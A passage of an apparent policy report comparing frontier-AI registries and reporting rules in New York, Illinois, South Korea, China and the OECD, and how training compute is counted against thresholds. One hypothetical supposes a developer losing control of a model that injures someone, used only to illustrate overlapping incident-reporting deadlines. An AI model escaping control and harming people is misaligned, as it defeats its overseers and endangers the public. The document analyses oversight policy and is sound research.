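New York would have one disclosure statement for the whole company. Readers of the public list could learn that the company had trained, or begun to train, at least one model above 10^26 operations, but not how many or which ones. The company would publish a transparency report on model A, but the Act does not require it to send DIGIT a copy. The statement would not need to change if the company trained ten more models, whereas the Commission would expect a notification for each new model above 10^25 operations that the company meant to sell in Europe.

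New York's filing has some advantages over the EU's. It would include the company's owners and three contacts whose job includes receiving questions from other governments' offices, although the Act does not expressly require them to answer. An international registry could therefore use the New York list to find developers and the EU notifications to find models. But if the company made only model B, it would not be on the New York list.

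### Incidents and internal use in New York

A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to DIGIT. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so the developer cannot wait for its investigation to finish. The separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

Large developers must send DIGIT a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months. Current guidance gives them 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so the first summaries should be due at the end of April 2027. A company can propose a different schedule, but DIGIT has to agree to it, whereas in California the company only has to inform the state of the change.

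New York has also opened a centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre can study only what companies disclose publicly (Engadget, *New York will independently test AI models*), so it could not check a model such as C.

### Illinois: the same duties, plus an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that most of the act's requirements apply to large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that its main duties closely resemble those in California and New York.

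Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Large developers also send the emergency agency regular summaries of their internal-use risks, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

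In Illinois, disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027. A year later, large developers must also have a published safety framework and an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California had dropped a similar audit requirement from SB 53.

An independent third party must audit the company's compliance with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The company publishes a redacted audit report and sends copies to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), a news article about the bill written before it became law.

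These audits could improve a registry even if they added no new fields to it. California, New York and the EU rely largely on a developer's own account of its tests, at least until an official questions it. An auditor with access to company records might discover that a published summary left out a bad result, or that the company had never assessed a model it used internally. But a compliance audit does not certify that a model is safe, and the first reports will not arrive until 2028.

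### South Korea: safety results for a national ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials described its safety duties for frontier AI as a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The EU had already been applying its own safety duties to systemic-risk models for more than five months, though South Korea may be the first single country with such duties.

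The Act has separate rules for generative AI, for "high-impact" uses in sensitive fields and for "high-performance" AI. The enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the Act's details, classes an AI system as high-performance if its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the figure as operations per second, but the word "cumulative" shows that the threshold is a total. A machine performing 10^26 operations per second would be a million times as fast as the clusters that Biden's order made reportable.

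South Korea's science ministry combined a training-compute threshold with further risk-based criteria in its draft notice on safety, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A foreign official who knew only a system's training compute might therefore be unable to tell whether its developer had to report it.

A developer of a high-performance system must:

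1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life
2. set up a way to manage safety incidents
3. submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, with time limits for reporting

The ministry therefore receives more than a company's name, and its files should help fill in the registry's risk-assessment field. But developers submit them under a duty to report on safety work, not a duty to announce a training run. It is unclear whether developers must also give the exact compute total, training dates or data centre.

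South Korea's law covers foreign developers whose conduct affects the Korean market. According to the US International Trade Administration, those without a local office must appoint a representative if they have total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million average daily users in South Korea. The representative could serve as the contact in a registry record.

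Enforcement in South Korea has started gently. In December 2025 the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines for a time (Yoo 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that the draft decree postponed the law's consequences and narrowed its reach so far that regulation became largely symbolic. That seems too harsh on the frontier rules, since a ministry can learn from reports without fining anyone. But while fines are suspended, companies have less reason to file on time and in detail.

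### What legislators copied and what they changed

New York took its definition of catastrophic risk from California, and the two states have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms. New York also uses California's 10^26 threshold, the rule that fine-tuning counts towards it, the $500 million revenue threshold and the four categories of incident. Both states require the same four items on an incident form, and the model's name is not one of them.

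New York mainly changed the procedures, sometimes fixing a weakness in California's version. For example, it copied California's equivalence clause but requires developers who use it to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when they file it.

South Korea borrowed much less. When officials chose 10^26, they considered overseas rules, including the American figure, but they applied the threshold to AI "systems" and attached different duties to it. Agreement on 10^26 is weak evidence that it is the right threshold, because the figure began as a stopgap in Biden's order.

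When jurisdictions copy each other's laws, a registry gets common definitions but may still receive separate reports of the same incident. Suppose a developer establishes on 3 March 2027 that it has lost control of a model and that somebody has been injured. It must report to DIGIT and two Illinois offices by 6 March, and to California by 18 March. If the reports do not name the model, an international office might count the incident three times.

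The states could reduce this problem by sharing reports with each other. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulation. An international registry might then request one set of state records instead of three, though it would still need permission to receive them.

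### Applying the six tests

| Test | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Large developer with a frontier model linked to the state; incidents at any frontier developer | Mostly the same size and revenue tests; incidents | System of at least 10^26 FLOP, possibly with risk criteria |
| Timing | Before operating in the state; 72 hours after identifying an incident | 72 hours for incidents; yearly audits from 2028 | Time limits for safety results; no known notice before training |
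| Recipient | DIGIT | Emergency agency and Attorney General | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Content | Company, owners and contacts; risk summaries | Risk summaries, incident reports and audits | Results of safety measures |
| Permission to share | "Other governmental entities", which the Act does not define | Foreign sharing unclear | Foreign sharing unclear |
| Durability | State statute | State statute | National statute, with the threshold in a decree |

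Of the three, South Korea has the most suitable recipient for notifications, because a national ministry can negotiate with other governments and a state's financial regulator or emergency agency normally cannot. However, South Korea's threshold may be easier to change, since the government can amend a decree without going through the legislature. The New York and Illinois laws are about as secure as SB 53 and equally open to federal pre-emption.

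## China: algorithm and generative AI filings

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, already publishes a list of generative AI services, which had grown to 1,245 entries by 31 October 2026. A company must file a service if the Chinese public can use it and it could shape opinion or mobilise people. No compute threshold applies, so the list contains many small chatbots. However, it could omit a frontier model that a company uses only internally.

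### The algorithm registry of 2022

China designed its first registry mainly for recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, news or products that a user sees. The rules, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), took effect on 1 March 2022. The filing website, where the public can look up filings, opened the same day, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

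The filing duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rules define neither phrase, but a news feed can presumably influence what people think about a protest, and a discussion forum can help them organise one.

A provider has 10 working days after launching such a service to submit its name, the service's form and field, the algorithm type, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. If the documents are complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. The provider must also report changes within 10 working days and the end of the service within 20, which should keep the registry reasonably up to date. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000.

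The 2022 rules already mentioned "generative or synthetic" algorithms. Separate rules on deep synthesis (artificially generated text, images, voices and video) took effect on 10 January 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *中国人工智能监管新规* (2023). Article 19 of those rules requires developers to file their algorithms in the same registry, as McKernon and colleagues noted in a 2024 review of AI registries.

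### The generative AI filing of 2023

Seven government departments issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 uses the same test of public opinion and social mobilisation but requires a security assessment as well as an algorithm filing, as 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The CAC has since run a separate filing procedure for generative AI alongside the older registry, and one product may appear in both.

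The Chinese term for both procedures, *bei'an*, means putting something on file, but the generative AI procedure is closer to a licence. A company reports a recommendation algorithm after launch, and officials mainly check that the documents are complete. For a generative AI service, officials test the product and can refuse to issue a filing number.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A system used only by a company's employees will generally be exempt, according to Sabio's guide for foreign companies, *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026). A Chinese developer that sold its model only abroad would apparently have nothing to file either.

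Suppose a Chinese company starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in January, finishes it in May, uses the model for its own research from June and plans a public launch in October. These rules would not require it to file anything when it began training or using the model. The company might apply in August, since Beijing's city government says filing there takes two months on average (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). If it cancelled the launch, it would never have to apply.

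### How a chatbot gets its filing number

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out these steps:

1. The company asks the provincial office of the internet regulator for a filing form.
2. It assesses the service and writes a security assessment report. It also prepares its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
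3. It submits these documents with test accounts, some of which have the service's extra content filters and some of which do not. Officials can then compare the model's own answers with those that users would see.
4. Provincial officials review the documents and test the chatbot. If it fails, the company changes the documents or the model and tries again.
5. The provincial office passes the application to the CAC, which carries out its own review and technical assessment. If the chatbot fails at this stage, the company has to file again from the beginning.
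6. If the chatbot passes, the CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to its public list.

The main guide to the self-assessment is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows how the tests work.

The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. If it draws the minimum sample of 1,000 questions, at least 900 of the chatbot's answers must be free of all 31 risks. Human reviewers check one sample and software checks another.

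The company also needs a bank of 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and it tests at least 300 of them. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions tested, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The company then tests 300 questions from another bank of 500 that the chatbot should answer. Some of these concern China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company should not be able to pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question.

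Eight of the 31 risks come under "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

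None of the 31 risks specifically covers biological weapons, autonomous hacking or loss of control. An answer that helped someone make a weapon might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security. But a chatbot could pass the assessment by refusing such questions, and officials would not learn how much the model could help someone who got around the refusals. Biden's order, by contrast, covered dangerous abilities even if a developer had added safeguards.

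The standard does address some weaknesses in the model itself. Companies must regularly check the model for backdoors, which are hidden ways to trigger unwanted behaviour, and audit the software they use to build it. In its introduction, CSET questions whether officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, so they at least know it well.

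### Registration for services built on a filed model

If a second company built a homework app that sent pupils' questions to the Guangzhou chatbot and displayed the answers, it would need only a registration (*dengji*), which a local office handles. It would not have to submit a security assessment report, and it would receive a registration number instead of a filing number. But if it fine-tuned the model or ran its own copy, it would need a full filing, according to Sabio.

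An app that uses a filed model must display the model's name and number. If that model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, officials could use these numbers to find the apps that depend on it. An international registry would benefit from linking models to apps in the same way.

Fine-tuned models make models harder to count. If ten companies each adapted the same open model and offered it to the public, China's list could contain ten filings plus the original developer's. The European Commission would normally expect one notification, and only if the original model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

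### What the lists show and what stays confidential

The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

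| Date | Services filed | Apps or functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC added 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures do not show how many models or AI companies China has.

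The older registry is larger. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the public records of both systems in April 2025 and found 3,739 entries, of which 3,234 were deep synthesis algorithms. About 22% came from state-linked organisations and 0.5% from foreign companies. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three, so entry counts are a poor guide to which companies are at the frontier.

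Filers described 971 of the 3,739 entries as "large models". Trivium suspected that most were lightly adapted copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. An international office would have to pick out the few frontier models without knowing any model's size.

A public entry gives the filing number, approval date, name of the service, company and province, and sometimes a short description. The number for a generative AI service combines a place, a name and a date. For example, "Beijing-MathGPT-20231016" is the number for a mathematics model from the education company TAL. A foreign official could use such a number to identify a particular service. None of the US laws provides for a similar number.

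The lists do not include the security assessment report, training-data details, blocked keywords, test questions or test accounts. The 2022 rules also require officials to protect trade secrets and personal information they learn during an assessment.

### Phones, companions and enforcement

In 2026 the CAC began announcing filings for generative AI that runs on phones. The first seven services, announced on 15 July, included Apple Intelligence, according to Sina's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Three more followed in September, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reported. The national standard requires such services to filter answers on the device itself and keep safety logs, so the rules still apply when a phone is offline.

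Apple's entry lists its technology company in Shanghai as the filer, but the service will use models from Alibaba and Baidu, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. An international registry should therefore be careful about copying company names, because it might record Apple as the developer of a model that Alibaba had trained.

GMT8 Press' *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (2026) reported in April that the CAC and four other departments had also issued rules on AI services that imitate human companions. The rules took effect in July, and the first companion service completed its filing in September or October. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) says companion services must undergo a security assessment at certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. China has thus adopted a numerical threshold for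 some AI services, but it is based on audience size, which fits the older concern with public opinion.

According to Chambers, officials may take down a public service that has not filed, and app stores have to check a service's compliance before listing it. The app-store check resembles the 2023 proposal by Hadfield and her co-authors to make customers check for registration, except that a few app stores do the checking. Such checks can be effective. In July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the required licence, as 解 and 赵 recount.

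The CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against violations, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree. It is unclear how many of them had failed to file.

### A working registry or a content-control system?

In their 2024 review, McKernon and colleagues considered China's registration requirements the earliest and most comprehensive of any government's, but concluded that their main purpose was to align algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda.

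There is good evidence that the registry works. The CAC issues unique numbers, publishes new entries every couple of months, records changes and links apps to the models they use. The list includes leading products such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). A Trivium writer found it "pretty incredible" that such a list existed and imagined how useful an American equivalent would be.

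The evidence for content control is equally strong, and more relevant to what the files could contribute to a registry of frontier models. A service's influence on the public triggers the filing duty, and the tests mostly concern what a chatbot may say. "Most comprehensive" was also a fairer description in 2024, before the EU's notification duty took effect. China still covers far more services, but the EU asks for more information about the dangers of the most capable models.

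The CAC could collect this information without building a new system. Its officials already have test accounts without the extra filters, so they could test a model for hacking ability or knowledge of biological weapons. They could also add a question about training compute to the filing form. Neither the standard nor the Guangzhou guide calls for these tests or a compute figure, but a government that has processed more than a thousand filings could probably handle the few extra questions needed for frontier models.

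### Applying the six tests

The Chinese trigger would be hard to use internationally because it requires a political judgement about whether a service can mobilise people, which depends on who can use the service as well as on the model. An international registry with a compute threshold would have to ask the CAC to select the relevant filings, and the CAC might first have to ask the companies how much compute they had used.

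China's filings come late for a frontier registry. They normally arrive shortly before public launch, by which time the EU might have known about the model for months. California, however, requires no filing with the state at that point.

The CAC is a more suitable recipient than a US state's emergency agency because it is a national authority, although its main work is regulating the internet. China also seems willing to join international AI bodies. According to Merits & Tree, Shanghai hosted the signing of an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. However, there is no sign that this body would receive the filings.

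A public entry identifies the developer or filing company and the service, and gives an approval date close to deployment. It also lists the province where the company filed, which may not be where it trained the model. The confidential file would add test results, mostly about content, and the company would presumably have given officials a contact. Training compute and training dates would probably still be missing.

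Anyone abroad can copy the public lists. The confidential files would be harder to share, because officials have to protect trade secrets and China restricts the export of some data.

Government departments issued both sets of rules and could presumably change them without a legislative vote. So far they have only extended the system, and the "interim" measures have lasted more than three years. China's planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on a national AI law, which could give the filings a firmer legal basis or replace them.

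## The OECD's Hiroshima Process reporting framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, already collects reports from leading AI developers on a common form and publishes them on one website. It had published 60 reports by 30 November 2026, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. But companies take part voluntarily and describe their general practices, not particular models or training runs.

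### From a G7 summit to an OECD questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That December its digital ministers adopted a policy framework that included a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems. The code lists 11 actions, such as reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

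In March 2024 the ministers committed to monitoring how companies applied the code, with the OECD's support (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). That summer the OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025 and invited the first reports by 15 April (OECD, 2025).

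Under the OECD's rules for participants, a company takes part as follows:

1. It checks that it is eligible. It must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI.
2. It answers every question and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
3. OECD staff check that the company is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true.
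4. The OECD publishes the report in full under the company's name.
5. The company files again within 12 months, or sooner if the OECD asks for a supplement.

A company that also commits to the code appears under the "HAIP Brand", a public list of participants with their logos. The OECD may remove a company that fails to report on time or acts inconsistently with its report.

### Thirty-nine questions about an organisation

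The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections.

| Section | Questions | What the company describes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 8 | How it classifies risks, tests systems before release, and uses outside experts and incident reports |
| Risk management and security | 8 | How it responds to risks and protects model weights, personal data and copyrighted material |
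| Transparency | 5 | Whether it publishes its systems' capabilities, limits, test results and data sources |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | How it trains staff, records incidents and shares information about them |
| Content authentication | 2 | How users can recognise an AI system or its output |
| Safety research | 4 | What it invests in safety and in reducing social and environmental risks |
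| Human and global interests | 4 | What it does for education, development and other public benefits |

Only the developer's name and country match the registry record closely. A company does not have to name a model or give its training compute, training dates or data centre, and the questionnaire has no field for a contact. The risk questions mostly concern methods. In the transparency section, for example, a company can confirm that it publishes test results without including any in its answer.

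Suppose a company files its report in June, starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in July and releases the model the following March. The OECD would not expect another report until that June, and the company could then describe the same policies again without mentioning the new model. In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice send a Model Report on each model by the time it is released.

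Companies sometimes name models as examples. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how more than 100 outside testers examined GPT-4o before its launch. But each company chooses its own examples, so readers cannot treat them as a full list of its models.

### Two answers to the same question

The first question concerns how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks. Anthropic's answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins "Please see the “Risk Identification” section of our Transparency Hub" and otherwise only explains how to find it. Most of Anthropic's other answers also refer readers to its website.

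OpenAI answered the first question at length. It said that models scoring "High" on dangerous capabilities need "safeguards that sufficiently minimize associated risks before they can be deployed", and that models scoring "Critical" need them before further development. It also listed eight areas of risk, including cyberattacks and privacy.

The short answer does not prove that Anthropic was less open, since its website may have contained as much detail. But by July 2026 the page it had referred readers to, *Voluntary Commitments*, described a compliance framework for SB 53, which California had not yet enacted when Anthropic filed its report. Someone using that page to learn how Anthropic classified risks in April 2025 might therefore read a later policy by mistake.

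Both companies answered "yes" when asked whether they used incident reports to help identify risks. These answers are easy to compare, but they do not show which incidents the companies studied or what they changed as a result.

### What analysts found in the first reports

Bogen and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, studied the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. The shortest had nine pages and the longest, Microsoft's, had 60. They list Anthropic's at 10 pages, Google's at 28 and OpenAI's at 30. A third of the companies used links extensively.

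Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on specific models, and only one took a mainly model-specific approach. Some did not know which approach the OECD wanted, or whether to write as a developer or a user of AI.

The reports also contained little evidence. Companies described red-team tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not clearly separate measures already in place from plans. Bogen and colleagues blame this partly on the questions, many of which invited companies to confirm that they had a policy without explaining how it worked. They also suggest that the developers under the closest public scrutiny may give less detail than they could, relying instead on documents they have already published.

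The Brookings study criticizes large developers fairly directly, even though Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings and one of the study's authors now works for Amazon Web Services. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, likewise attributes the wide variation between reports partly to the unstructured form.

The OECD (2025) found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society as a whole. Nobody had verified the reports, so the finding may partly reflect which companies have the staff to describe their practices well.

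### Who has reported and who has not

The table is based on the OECD's list of reports as it stood on 30 November 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 25 | 35 |
| Main countries | Japan 9, United States 7 | France 10, Japan 8, United States 7 |
| Large US developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google |

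Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 appear to have reported again. Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks are among the nine that appear not to have. SoftBank's only report was more than 19 months old by the end of November, despite the annual reporting rule.

Nineteen organisations reported for the first time in 2026. They include the Canadian model developer Cohere, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and others not known for training frontier models. The higher total therefore does not show that the OECD covers more of the frontier than in 2025.

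Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI have no report on the list for either year. Mistral and Amazon were among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version of the form, according to the OECD (2026), but neither had a 2026 report on the list. No Chinese company has reported in either year. Chinese companies are probably ineligible, because China is not an OECD member and does not appear to meet either of the other conditions.

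### The 2026 revision

The OECD gathered feedback on the original form in 2025 and launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter form for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD could keep its expectations for everyone else. The OECD simplified the main form instead, to attract small and medium-sized companies.

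In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, respondents first state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI systems. This should make it easier to pick out the model developers. Many questions now have boxes to tick, which should make answers easier to compare, and some cover new subjects:

- whether the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, that trigger stronger safeguards
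- whether national AI safety institutes take part in its tests
- how it assesses the risks of AI agents that act independently or interact with one another
- whether it isolates test environments and restricts their access to the internet

The July attack on Hugging Face soon made the last subject topical. But a ticked box applies to the whole company, so an official could not tell from it which model the company was testing or whether the restrictions were in place during a particular test.

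Bogen and colleagues recommended separate questions for different roles and a mix of structured and open answers. The changes the OECD announced do not include some of their other recommendations. They wanted companies to disclose which parts of a report outsiders had audited, and suggested that a major incident or a jump in capability should prompt an update. They also wanted to admit companies from 13 countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, whose governments support the Hiroshima process but which may not meet the eligibility conditions.

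### Whether to build on it

The best reason to build on the framework is that an international body, the OECD, already runs it and has staff who receive, publish and analyse the reports. Organisations in nine countries used the scheme in 2026. Anyone may read the results, so no government has to give permission to share them. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) welcomed the common format and argued that compatible rules help companies that operate in several countries. However, the group was supporting voluntary reporting and might not support a compulsory registry.

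Companies can use one form in many countries without governments accepting it in place of their own. The OECD warns that participation does not count as compliance with any other framework. OpenAI must still notify the European Commission of its models and send incident reports to California, whatever it tells the OECD.

Critics can object that the OECD would be publishing claims it had not checked. Its main sanction is to remove a company from a list the company joined voluntarily. Authorities such as the European Commission could check the claims instead. Disclosing audits, as Bogen and colleagues propose, would also help readers judge which claims to trust. Neither would help much with a developer that no authority supervises and no auditor has examined.

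Confidentiality is a harder problem. Companies must not put confidential information in their reports, so a developer could not use the form to disclose a secret training run. The participation rules let the OECD request "additional non-public supporting information", which might be the basis for a confidential channel, but they do not explain how the OECD would protect this information or who could read it. A registry could avoid the problem by recording models only after their release, but it would then miss runs in progress.

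Changing the eligibility rules might not bring China into the framework. China is not among the 13 countries that Bogen and colleagues want to admit, and its companies might not want to report under a G7 code even if they could. The OECD could instead copy entries from China's public list of generative AI services, but this would leave much of each resulting registry record blank.

### What a model registry would require

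| Test | Framework now | Needed for a model registry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An organisation's decision to take part | A model or training run above an agreed threshold |
| Timing | About once a year | At the start of training, at release and after important changes |
| Recipient | OECD | OECD or another body able to keep secrets |
| Content | The organisation's practices | The seven fields for each model |
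| Permission to share | All reports are public | Rules on who may read confidential entries |
| Durability | Depends on companies and governments continuing to support it | National laws or an agreement that requires filing |

As a small first step, the OECD could ask model developers to attach a list of their released models to each annual report, with the name, version, release date, a contact and a link to the published safety report. Leading developers already publish most of this, so they would have little reason to refuse. If they also updated the list with each release, readers would not have to wait for the next annual report to learn of a new model.

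Training compute would be harder to add, because a developer may regard the figure as a trade secret and the OECD cannot compel anyone to disclose it. A voluntary list would also omit models that companies use only internally and models from developers that stay out of the scheme, as Meta and xAI have so far.

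## Thresholds compared: which models each rule catches, and when

Five of the laws described so far use a compute threshold. The EU sets it at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set it at 10^26. Developers also need to know which computing to include in the total, and the US laws leave much of that open. For a model near 10^26, what is included can determine whether those laws apply.

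### The triggers side by side

For comparison, the table includes the abandoned BIS proposal and two schemes without a compute threshold. It omits the OECD, which accepts a report from any eligible organisation, whatever the size of its models.

| Rule | Trigger | What the total covers | When the first duty arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Greater than 10^25 floating-point operations | Cumulative training of one model | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold |
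| California, SB 53 | Greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Original run and later modifications | Usually at release, though the company becomes a frontier developer when training starts |
| New York | As in California | As in California | For large developers, before operating in the state |
| Illinois | Above 10^26 operations | Probably as in California | Within 72 hours of an incident |
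| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP, possibly with risk criteria | Cumulative training | When safety results are due; no known notice before training |
| BIS proposal, 2024 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | One training run | Each quarter, for runs planned within six months |
| China | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | No compute figure | Before public launch, for generative AI |
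| US framework, June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | No compute figure | Before release to trusted partners, if the developer takes part |

The difference between "at least" and "greater than" hardly matters, because no developer can estimate its compute that precisely. The units could matter more, because the EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations. A company that trained partly with integer arithmetic might argue that this part does not count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advised the EU to write "operations" instead, as the US texts do. The Commission's guidelines tell providers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, but do not expressly mention integers.

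The rules also cover different kinds of model. Suppose a weather agency trained a forecasting model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The EU and California rules would exclude it because they apply only to models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The BIS proposal applied to "any AI model training run" above its threshold so, read literally, it would have required the agency to report. None of the five laws appears to have an equivalent of Biden's 10^23 threshold for biological models, so a specialised genome model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations would now fall far below every threshold.

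Both the EU and California consider the compute a developer plans to use, but only the EU requires a filing based on the plan alone.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the machines that trained it. The European Commission accepts either method in its guidelines.

The first method uses the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, the words or parts of words in the training data. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

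training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This formula suits large language models in which every parameter processes every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their developers would count only these "active" parameters.

A hypothetical Model A has 4 × 10^11 active parameters and is trained on 2.5 × 10^13 tokens. Its pre-training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations. A developer that counted a multiplication and an addition as a single operation would get half that figure. BIS ruled out this way of counting in its proposal, but SB 53 has no such rule.

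The second method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves. In one worked example, the Commission assumes a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 20,000 such chips would take about 70 days to pre-train Model A.

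The methods use different records, so an official who had both estimates could compare them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025; not the 2024 paper), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses such a comparison as one way to verify a developer's figure. It also considers protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, which could reveal undeclared runs. No such check is routine yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the regimes it reviewed had an independent technical means of verifying reported compute.

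### What the EU counts

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines apply this rule to the most common cases.

| Computing used for | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public cannot access | Yes, including data the developer discards |
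| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
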